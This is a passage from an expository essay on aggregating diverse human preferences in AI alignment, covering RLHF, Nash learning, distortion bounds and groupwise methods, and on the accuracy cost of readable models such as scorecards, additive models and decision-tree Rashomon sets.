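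Siththaranjan, Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data. Their example is a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. If 80% of its users come from high-income families, most raters will prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. RLHF then trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the money.

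Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the pooled order matches the order of average utilities if individual utilities vary around the average in the same way for every answer, and independently from one answer to the next. This may describe careless raters, but it doesn't fit the Pell Grant example, where opinions on one answer vary widely and split by income. The same researchers also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

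### Paraphrases, tactics and shared weights

A Borda winner can change when other options are added or removed, and with AI models, adding a paraphrase is enough. Suppose there is a third, evasive reply that changes the subject. 35 people rank the replies blunt, cautious, evasive; 25 rank them blunt, evasive, cautious; and 40 rank them cautious, evasive, blunt. The blunt reply wins 60% of its comparisons and the cautious reply 57.5%. If we then add a paraphrase of the evasive reply that everyone considers equivalent to the original, the blunt reply still wins 60%, but the cautious reply rises to 63% and becomes the Borda winner, even though a majority prefers the blunt reply to every alternative.

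Language models produce paraphrases constantly, so this weakness matters more for them than for elections. Halpern's survey describes a fix that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers it represents. The two evasive replies would then share one reply's weight, and the blunt reply would lead again. The method still requires someone to define which answers count as similar.

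Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 35 people in the first group claimed to prefer the evasive replies to the cautious one, the cautious reply's win rate would fall to 40% and the blunt one would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive. As with reported weights, it matters most when raters have a stake in the result.

Real reward models cannot set each answer's score independently, because they must also score answers that no rater has seen. Linear social choice studies the simplest restriction, in which the reward is a linear function of an answer's features. Halpern and colleagues report that such a model can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

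Suppose 60% of raters like bluntness, 40% dislike it equally strongly, and everybody slightly values clarity. They compare every pair of these four replies:

| Reply | Bluntness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0.02 |
| Y | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 3 | 1 |

Everyone prefers X to W. In every other pair the blunter reply wins 60% of the time, whether the difference in bluntness is 1 or 3. A linear score based on bluntness alone would predict a much higher win rate for a gap of 3 than for a gap of 1. The best fit therefore gives bluntness a weight of 0.26 and clarity a weight of −0.28. This lowers the score of Z, which is also the clearest reply, but it ranks W above X. Averaging the raters' own weights would always rank X above W, because every rater's weights do.

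### How much average utility a method can lose

Distortion measures the damage to average utility:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves

A perfect method scores 1. A model that always gives the blunt reply scores 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33. The score depends on where zero utility is set. If the 60 valued the two replies at 1 and 0.5, the gap between the replies would be the same, but the score would fall to 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17.

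Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how bad the ratio can get over all possible populations, given Bradley-Terry raters and unlimited data. They found that if each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For sharp choices this is close to β/2. The proof uses one valuable answer and many nearly worthless ones. For example, with β = 10, 4.8% of people value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The small group's strong preferences offset the large group's weak ones, so every comparison splits 50–50. The special answer has five times the average utility of any other, but it can't be identified from the data.

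Asking each person more questions would help, because a 50–50 result can come from a population that is indifferent or from one split between two passionate camps. If each person answers the same question twice, independently, indifferent people contradict themselves half the time and passionate ones almost never do. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of raters. To use this method, developers must record which answers came from the same person, information that is lost when answers are pooled.

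Gölz and colleagues first compared methods with no limit on how far training may change the model. Without that limit, RLHF always gives the Borda winner. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, replaces scores with a game in which two versions of the model each produce an answer and a random rater picks the better one. The goal of training is a version that no rival beats more than half the time. If one answer beats each of the others, this version always gives that answer. If three equal groups of raters rank three answers XYZ, YZX and ZXY, each answer loses to another by two to one, so this version gives each answer a third of the time.

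| Choice sharpness β | Nash learning, worst case | RLHF without a limit, upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. The proof uses the fact that the Nash solution at least ties with every rival, including the version with the highest average utility. Bounding the logistic curve above and below with straight lines then limits how much average utility the Nash solution can lose. RLHF's upper bound is the square of Nash learning's because its proof has to use the straight lines twice. RLHF's true worst case lies between the two columns, and for large β it is at least about β, which is twice Nash learning's.

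These guarantees are for the worst-case population, and the difference between the methods often disappears in an ordinary one. In the neighbour example with β = 10, the blunt reply wins 59.6% of comparisons, so Nash learning also gives it every time, and the 40 people who care more get nothing from either method.

### Why two analyses of RLHF disagree

In practice, developers limit how far training may move a model from its starting behaviour, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning keeps its guarantee under such a limit, while RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

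Their construction uses three answers, here with β = 10. Nearly everyone values a popular answer at 1, a useful answer at 0.1 and a niche answer at 0. The other three people in 10,000 value the niche answer at 1 and the others at 0. Almost every comparison includes the popular answer, so the rewards of the other two depend mainly on how often they beat it. The niche answer does so 0.035% of the time, because of the few people who value it, and the useful answer 0.027%. The niche answer therefore receives a higher reward than the useful one. The starting model almost never produces the popular answer, and the limit prevents training from making it common. Training therefore favours the niche answer, whose average utility is over 300 times lower than the useful answer's.

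The example depends on raters mostly judging an answer that the model hardly ever gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the starting model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) answers this for RLHF with clipped rewards, where developers cap extreme scores before training. In a representative setting, distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's frequency in the comparisons to its frequency in the starting model's output. When the two frequencies match, distortion grows only in proportion to β, as it does for Nash learning. The paper's lay summary concludes that RLHF does not usually fail just because users differ.

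Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, and their results are compatible because the pessimistic one lets an adversary choose the comparison data, while the optimistic one ties the data to the model and clips the rewards. Developers can come close to the optimistic conditions by asking raters to compare fresh answers from the model they are about to train, but reusing comparisons collected for another model departs from those conditions. Public leaderboards have a similar weakness. Gölz and colleagues warn that Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' pairwise votes, deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, and that for some ways of pairing models the loss has no upper limit.

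Even the favourable bound is a modest guarantee. It matches the best possible bound only up to a constant factor, which could be large enough to matter at any realistic sharpness. It also applies only to the average over all users, so a model can satisfy it while serving a minority badly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) identifies a related gap in the training data. At the RLHF solution, the welfare effects of small changes cancel on average across the data sources, whereas the best weighting of the sources would make the effect zero for each one.

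### A guarantee for every group

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) drops the assumption that everyone must receive the same answers. Chatbots with user accounts already have some information about their users, such as custom instructions and memory of earlier conversations. The developer names groups of users in advance, and a user can belong to more than one, such as parents and people under 30.

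Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) keeps a separate set of answer probabilities for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the sets for their groups. After each comparison, it updates every group that includes the rater. The group's probabilities shift towards answers that win, and its weight changes according to how well it does against the current mixture. With enough data, each group gets the same worst-case distortion that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population, measured against the best single set of probabilities for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer, and the limit on training permits it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

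Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Each person in the training data contributed one simulated comparison, and the researchers used the held-out ratings as utilities. The six overlapping groups included one containing everyone and others based on age, expertise and having children. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with GLHF, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 with a coffee chosen at random. Random choice beat the trained population-wide methods on this measure because they raised average utility at the expense of some groups.

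The coffee test supports the approach but does not show how much it would help a chatbot. The researchers picked the groups partly because a reserved sample showed that their tastes differed, and they did not test RLHF. In the main test, people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which makes β infinite, and the theory gives no guarantee in that case. A second test used a language model to rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" under 16 invented personas. GLHF's advantage was larger there (1.07 against 1.36 for Nash learning), but those ratings are not evidence of how people disagree.

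The guarantee also covers only the listed groups. If the list omits income, low-income students have no protection in the Pell Grant case unless a listed group happens to capture them.

### What each alternative gives up

The table compares the options using the neighbour example. It assumes that β = 10 and that each method has all the information it needs about the two groups.

| Method | Blunt replies | Average utility of the 60 | Average utility of the 40 | Overall average |
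|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF or Nash learning | 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Highest average utility | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Protecting the worst-off group | 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Lottery in proportion to group size | 60% | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Separate models | each group's favourite | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits a reward model to each group and trains the language model to maximise the average reward of whichever group does worst. Group size has no influence, so if the 40 people were only four, everyone would still get the cautious reply a third of the time. The method needs utilities that are comparable between groups. Doubling the utilities of the 60 would cut the share of blunt replies from two-thirds to a half. Fitted rewards reflect both how much people care and how consistently they choose, so a group could lose influence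 simply by answering consistently.

Group Robust Preference Optimization, a related method, instead minimises the training error of whichever group has the highest error. Brodkey and colleagues object that a group with a lower error can still be far from the best result available to it.

A lottery weighted by group size gives each group its preferred reply in proportion to its size over many conversations, but each conversation has one user, who may get the wrong reply. If 60% of users prefer one reply and 40% prefer another, a lottery that ignores who is asking gives 48% of users the reply they like less, compared with 40% if the model always follows the majority. A lottery is better suited to repeated decisions that affect everyone than to private advice.

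Another approach keeps one model but records the disagreement. Distributional preference learning, the method named in the title of Siththaranjan's paper, predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. The researchers tested it on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. They measured how often each reward model gave the higher reward to a harmful answer when the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning one designed to get around a model's safety training.

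| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, average used | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Trained on both, range of scores, low end used | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted rewards, which penalises answers that one set of raters would condemn. The range alone did not help. This caution is a drawback where disagreement is legitimate, because a bland reply worth 0.1 to everybody would beat both the blunt and the cautious reply, each of which is worth nothing to somebody. The researchers tested only the reward models' preferences between prepared answers and did not use the reward models to train a chatbot.

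Brodkey and colleagues describe a 2025 method that learns a collection of reward models in which the share of models that rank an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. The method doesn't need raters' names or predefined groups. It preserves the raters' disagreement, but a developer must still decide which answer to give.

Separate models do best in the table by a wide margin, because nobody has to compromise. Using them requires knowing who is asking and having enough data about each person or group. Some methods reduce the data needed by predicting a new group's preferences from a few examples or by assuming that people's rewards share a common structure. Separate models can give two people different advice about their neighbours, but they cannot help when one decision binds everybody, as when Ruth, Omar and Lena have a single kidney to allocate.

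### Preferences that should not count

All these methods assume that every rater's preference deserves some weight. Critics of pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI models reflect diverse values, object that some preferences deserve none, such as a preference for false answers, answers that demean other people, or instructions for hurting someone. They argue that representing raters with such preferences more faithfully makes the model worse.

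The objection is strongest against the methods that best protect minorities. Suppose 1% of raters assign a value of 1 to an abusive reply and 0 to a civil one, and the rest do the reverse. A method that protects the worst-off group would produce abuse half the time. A proportional lottery would produce it in 1% of replies, and a separate model for the 1% would produce it whenever they asked. RLHF would suppress it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against catering to the people with the most extreme preferences, even though ignoring intense preferences harms the low-income students in their own example.

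Pluralists can respond that RLHF suppresses the abusive reply only because few people want it. It suppresses information about the Pell Grant for the same reason, and it would favour abuse if a majority enjoyed it. Counting votes cannot show whether a minority's preference comes from a need or a grudge. Someone has to decide that on other grounds, and pluralists would prefer that they do so openly, before the votes are counted.

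The mathematics allows developers to first exclude certain answers for everyone and then aggregate preferences over the rest. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, measured against the best permitted alternative. The proof by Gölz and colleagues works for any closed and convex set of permitted behaviours, and banning particular answers leaves such a set. People who wanted a banned answer keep their full say over the others. Excluding answers for everyone is fairly easy to defend for questions of fact, since two of the six answers about the sky in Brodkey's test were wrong.

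Exclusions are harder to defend where people dispute what counts as demeaning or dangerous. Publicly written principles for an AI model can state the exclusions, but Halpern and colleagues point out that the principles come from combining differing views, and that somebody must use discretion when they conflict. The two sides therefore differ most over whether people can agree on a short list of exclusions more easily than on the answers themselves. This depends on facts about people that we can't establish with theorems about aggregation.

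## Tests on datasets: what readable rules cost in accuracy

A committee that insists on a rule its members can read may have to accept worse predictions. To measure any loss, researchers fit a readable model and a black box to the same records and compare their predictions on cases that were not used to fit either model. A black box is a model whose calculations are too complicated for anyone to follow, or whose owner keeps them secret. Most of these tests concern outcomes that records can confirm, such as death or loan default, but the readable models take the same forms as rules for allocating kidneys or donated food.

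The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### Score cards with whole-number points

Doctors use hundreds of score cards that need no computer. The CHADS2 card, for example, estimates the risk of a stroke:

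| Patient's history | Points |
|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 |
| High blood pressure | 1 |
| Aged 75 or over | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or mini-stroke | 2 |

An 80-year-old with diabetes scores 2, which the card converts to a risk of 4.0%. A score of 0 means a risk of 1.9%, and the maximum of 6 means 18.2%.

A panel of experts chose those points. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present a method called RiskSLIM that finds the points from data. It minimises

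average prediction loss + C × (number of features with non-zero points)

where each feature's points must be a whole number in a small range, such as −5 to 5. The loss for one case is the negative logarithm of the probability that the card gave to what actually happened. If the card predicts a 90% risk, the loss is 0.11 when the event occurs and 2.30 when it does not. C is the price of an extra line on the card. With C at 0.01, a feature stays only if it lowers the average loss by more than 0.01.

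Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints a RiskSLIM card that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. Its five lines assign points based on age at release and earlier arrests. The logistic formula used in the Bradley-Terry model then turns the total into a risk. A total of 0 points means a 27% risk, 1 point means 50% and 2 points mean 73%.

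Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression can discard useful features. If three features each have a weight of 0.4, all three round to zero, although together they would raise a 50% risk to 77%. RiskSLIM instead searches directly among scorecards with whole-number weights. With 20 features and 11 possible weights for each, there are more than 10²⁰ cards, so the algorithm cannot try them all. It approximates the loss from below with flat planes, which gives a lower limit on the loss for a whole region of cards. If that limit is higher than the loss of the best card found so far, the algorithm discards the region. On artificial data with 50,000 cases and 20 features, Ustun and Rudin's algorithm came within 10% of the best result in 9 minutes and found the best card in just under four hours.

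A completed search proves that no permitted card fits the training data better than the one it finds. This helps people who want to add their own requirements, such as a maximum number of lines or a limit on the difference in positive prediction rates between two groups. If the best permitted card still predicts badly, they know their requirements are too strict and a better search would not help. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) keeps the whole-number card but aims for a high AUC instead of a low loss, and limits how many questions the user has to answer.

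### One curve for each feature

Whole-number points suit yes-or-no questions. They are clumsy for body temperature, where low and high readings are both dangerous, and so is a linear scoring rule, which has to treat every extra degree alike. A generalised additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve:

score = constant + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

To score a patient, a reader finds the patient's value on each curve and adds up the heights. A linear scoring rule is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. An extended version, the GA2M, adds a few heat maps for pairs of features that matter in combination.

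The standard example of why it is useful to be able to read a model comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A model made of readable rules learned from the project's data the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying.

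Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, explain that pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. A hospital that used the model to decide admissions would have sent home the kind of patients who had survived because of that care. The project team chose logistic regression over neural networks because, although they knew ways to repair the asthma error in a neural network, they could not tell what other errors of the same kind it contained.

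Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA2M with 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairwise terms to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Because the model adds its terms together, either edit leaves the other terms unchanged. Removing asthma from the records and refitting the model would be less safe, since the terms for related features such as wheezing could then reproduce part of the pattern.

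*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, software for making this kind of repair. The user selects part of a curve and flattens it, smooths it or forces it to keep rising. In the pneumonia model, predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, to about the level of patients 30 years younger. A team that included a physician raised it to match the risk of slightly younger patients. Overall accuracy dropped by 0.0004, or two extra errors among the 5,000 patients in the sample. The edit affected only 28 of those patients, so it could hardly have changed overall accuracy, however much it mattered to them. The software also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

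Test accuracy is the wrong way to judge the asthma edit. The test records come from the same hospitals, which gave patients with asthma extra care, so a model that repeats the error will predict those records better. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model is correct for an insurer, who wants to predict outcomes under current care, but needs repair before a doctor uses it to decide who gets that care.

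Some edits depend on values as well as medical facts. In a model of sepsis risk in children, a physician on Wang's team raised the scores for very low blood pressure readings, many of them probably measurement errors, because a false alarm is less harmful than a missed case. Wang and colleagues note that the opposite holds in screening for prostate cancer. They also asked seven data scientists to edit a loan model that gave applicants with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience of borrowing. But two of the five removed it, one of them because applicants should not be penalized for having no debt. A third kept it, and a fourth wanted to consult finance experts first. Editing the curve revealed their disagreement, but they would still have needed an aggregation rule to settle it.

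Additive models can also become too complex to read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that too many curves could overwhelm a doctor, and the pneumonia model had 56 terms. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that popular methods, such as the explainable boosting machine (EBM), produce heat maps so irregular that nobody can check them against what experts know. His alternative restricts each heat map to a single lopsided hill. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as GA2Ms.

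### Correcting a concept in the middle

Cards and curves work only if the features already mean something to the reader, and a single pixel of a photograph does not. A concept bottleneck model therefore first predicts named concepts from the image, then makes the decision from those concepts alone. To identify a bird, for instance, the model might first estimate whether the bird has a yellow throat and striped wings. If it mistakes a shadow for a black throat, the user can correct that concept and the model will recompute the species.

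This works as intended only if each concept score carries no information beyond the concept it names. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts an experiment in which the scores carried extra information, a problem researchers call leakage. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4". If the first stage gave only yes-or-no answers, the second could classify 3s and 4s but would have to guess for the other eight digits, so it would be right about 60% of the time. But the first stage usually passes on probabilities. Suppose 9s tend to get a 3% chance of being a 4, because the shapes are similar, and 7s get 0.1%. The second stage can learn to recognise a 9 from the 3%, while a person reading that number would conclude only that the digit is not a 4.

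Because of leakage, even an accurate correction can make the final answer worse. If a user changes the 3% to zero, the model loses the clue that identified the 9. Restricting concepts to yes or no reduces leakage, but in the tests in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), yes-or-no models started far less accurate than the paper's own models, which are trained with a penalty on extra information. The yes-or-no models also improved slowly when users corrected only a few concepts, while the paper's own models became more accurate with every group of concepts corrected.

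Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always bad. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) holds that it makes models harder to read and to correct. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) disputes that it makes them harder to correct, citing several designs that allow leakage and respond to corrections at least as well as others, provided the correction does not erase the leaked information. This defence is most persuasive when the list of concepts is incomplete, because leakage can then supply what the list omits. But leakage still makes the model harder to read. A committee might correct a patient's "urgent" score and get a better decision without knowing whether the score also carries information about the patient's income.

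### Choosing among equally accurate rules

Very different models often fit the same records about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains every model that performs within a chosen margin of the best one.

Decision trees are commonly scored by their error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf, or end point. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the best tree has five leaves and a 20% error rate, for a score of 0.25. With a margin of 0.01, the set includes trees that score up to 0.26. A tree with four leaves and 22% error is in the set because it scores 0.26, while a tree with eight leaves and 19% error is excluded because it scores 0.27.

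Older algorithms grow one tree by choosing the most useful question at each step. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) describes an algorithm that searches the whole space of trees and lists every one that qualifies. The search can skip a partly built tree, and everything that could grow from it, once its lowest possible score exceeds the limit. Producing the full list still takes a great deal of memory and time. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) describe an approximate method that regularly recovers almost the whole set using orders of magnitude less memory and time.

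A list like this lets people apply values they would struggle to write into a formula. If one tree relies on an applicant's age and another, half a percentage point less accurate, relies on payment history, a lender can choose the second and know how much accuracy it gives up on the available data. *VAR* (2025) describes TimberTrek, an interactive chart for browsing such trees and weighing simplicity against fairness. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) proposes comparing the models in a set for fairness, privacy and causal reasoning before choosing one.

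The choice of tree matters even when the differences in accuracy are small. Two trees that are each right about 80% of people can disagree about as many as 40% of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. People with different values may also want different trees from the same set, and comparing accuracy cannot resolve that disagreement.

### Whether the trade-off is a myth

Rudin started a long dispute by calling it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict, particularly for tables of data whose columns have natural meanings. She supported this claim with examples. Her theory of why readable models do well relies partly on Rashomon sets. If many different models are almost equally accurate, she reasoned, at least one of them is probably simple.

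One of Rudin's examples was a three-rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 items of information. Rudin also cited a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by FICO, in which readable models did as well as black boxes. In her own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them led to significant improvements.

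The COMPAS comparison is weak support for a general claim. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without standard machine learning, so matching it does not mean matching the best black box. Caruana and colleagues made a more direct comparison, with these AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
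| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (trees built in sequence) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairwise terms matched or beat both black boxes. Logistic regression scored 0.014 below the best model on one task and 0.031 below it on the other. The loss in accuracy therefore depends on how simple the readable model has to be.

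### Newer competitors

Black boxes have improved since then. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. The models included EBM, several forms of boosted trees, and tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables so that they can make predictions about a new one without further training. With conventional tuning, the boosted-tree method CatBoost ranked first. When the researchers also combined several tuned versions of each model, neural networks were strongest on average. On smaller datasets, foundation models led even without tuning, and none of these leading models is readable.

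*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found an AUC of 0.917 for the black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and described the difference as a real loss in performance. Out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black box ranked about 17 more correctly than the additive model. Results also depend on which readable model is tested. The interpretable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the paper's datasets but did slightly worse than XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, on several. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (2025), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues tested newer additive models against black boxes because older comparisons may have used weak readable models.

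Foundation models now lead the rankings. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by the model's own developers, states that its strongest version beats every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena. In Elo, a rating system from chess, a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of contests. A win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1, so the rating shows how often the model wins but not how much more accurate it is.

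Rudin's literal claim still holds, because she denied only that a trade-off is necessary, and a few datasets without one are enough to prove that. Her broader statement that the difference is often insignificant needs more care. In the comparison that found a real loss of accuracy, the additive model's AUC was 0.017 lower. That loss may be acceptable if people will use the curves to find errors like the asthma pattern, but not if nobody will look at them. The figure also doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost with a five-line card, which is far simpler than a full set of curves.

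### Where readable models fall behind

Additive models do worst when features matter only in combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies this as the drawback of their simple form. Suppose a disease develops only in people who have an odd number of three unrelated genes, each carried by half of people. No single gene or pair of genes changes the risk, so an additive model would predict 50% for everyone, even if it included heat maps for pairs of genes. A decision tree could capture the pattern with eight leaves. But the same paper notes that trees fall behind neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features.

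Readable rules most clearly lose accuracy on raw images and text. A curve for the brightness of one pixel is useless, because the same bird can appear anywhere in the picture. A sum over separate words can't distinguish "urgent, not routine" from "routine, not urgent". Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision. She proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. A reader can see which parts the network matched, but a neural network still computes the similarity. Similarly, in the earlier example of rating a chatbot's replies for bluntness and clarity, people can read the two weights, but another model has to score the bluntness.

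Another option is to keep the black box and add a second model that explains it. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found that using a second model lost little of what the paper's additive model would have shown. Rudin objects that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. People who want to change a rule also can't do so by editing the explanation, because the black box stays the same.

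### Accuracy about what?

The Florida data record arrests rather than crimes. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, a model can predict arrests well and still mislead a judge about who commits offences. Making a model readable does not remove this problem. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another readable additive model, cautions that its rules may reflect bias or quirks of measurement and warns against treating them as causal without checking. In the pneumonia records, for example, the heart rate was entered as zero for 91% of patients because staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal, so the model's curve between 40 and 120 beats a minute is based on no patients.

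These comparisons also classify a model as readable by its form, without testing whether users can read it. Accuracy can only be measured against a recorded outcome. Hospital records can show how long transplant recipients lived, so researchers can test a prediction of the years a patient would gain. But the records contain no correct answer for how many of those years one dependent should outweigh, so Ruth and Lena cannot use scores on such a dataset to decide which of them has the better weights.

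## Tests on recorded choices: whether a simple model captures how a person decides

We can infer from Ruth's choices how many life-years she treats one dependent as outweighing, although hospital records cannot show how many one should outweigh. The idea of modelling a person from their choices predates electronic computers. In 1923 Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, proposed using linear models to work out what a corn judge was thinking.

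### Models that beat the experts they copied

Psychologists first asked whether a model of an expert could do the expert's job. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists who had read the personality-test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients. They had used the 11 scores in each profile to rate the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a linear scoring rule to each psychologist's ratings without using the patients' actual diagnoses, then checked both the ratings and the rules' results against those diagnoses.

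On average, the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models of the psychologists averaged 0.31, and 86% of them did better than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still did better.

His explanation was that people apply their own policies inconsistently. A bored or tired psychologist may rate the same profile differently on another day, whereas a model always rates it the same way. But a linear model also loses any real insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as a warning sign in a particular combination of scores. An equation from earlier research on judgement separates the two effects:

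judge's accuracy = (model's accuracy × fit between model and judge) + accuracy from what the model leaves out

The fit, which is the correlation between the model's ratings and the judge's, averaged 0.77. The first part is therefore 0.31 × 0.77 = 0.24, and the second added a little under 0.05. The psychologists lost about 0.07 by departing from their own linear policies and regained less than 0.05.

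Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. The average reached 0.35, and fitting a model to it did not improve it further, because averaging had already cancelled out most of the individual errors. Averaging works well here because each patient has one diagnosis and much of the disagreement between psychologists is error, whereas Ruth, Omar and Lena would still disagree even if none of them made mistakes.

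### Equal weights did better still

The models might have succeeded because they captured the experts' sense of what matters most. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a test of this idea. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan put all the features on a common scale and replaced the experts' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each feature, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They also tried giving every feature the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the correct answers.

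| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

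Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, and equal weights beat both in every task. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to look at but bad at combining it. He cites a study in which doctors coded the features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model using the coded features did.

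The exact weights matter little in these tasks because different weighted sums tend to rise and fall together. If X and Y are unrelated features on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. That is close enough for predicting grades, but it may not be for choosing between patients. The two lists of weights are 37° apart, so by the agreement formula used for parameter averaging, they favour different patients in about 20% of pairs. If X is life-years and Y is waiting time, Ruth and Omar would disagree about those pairs.

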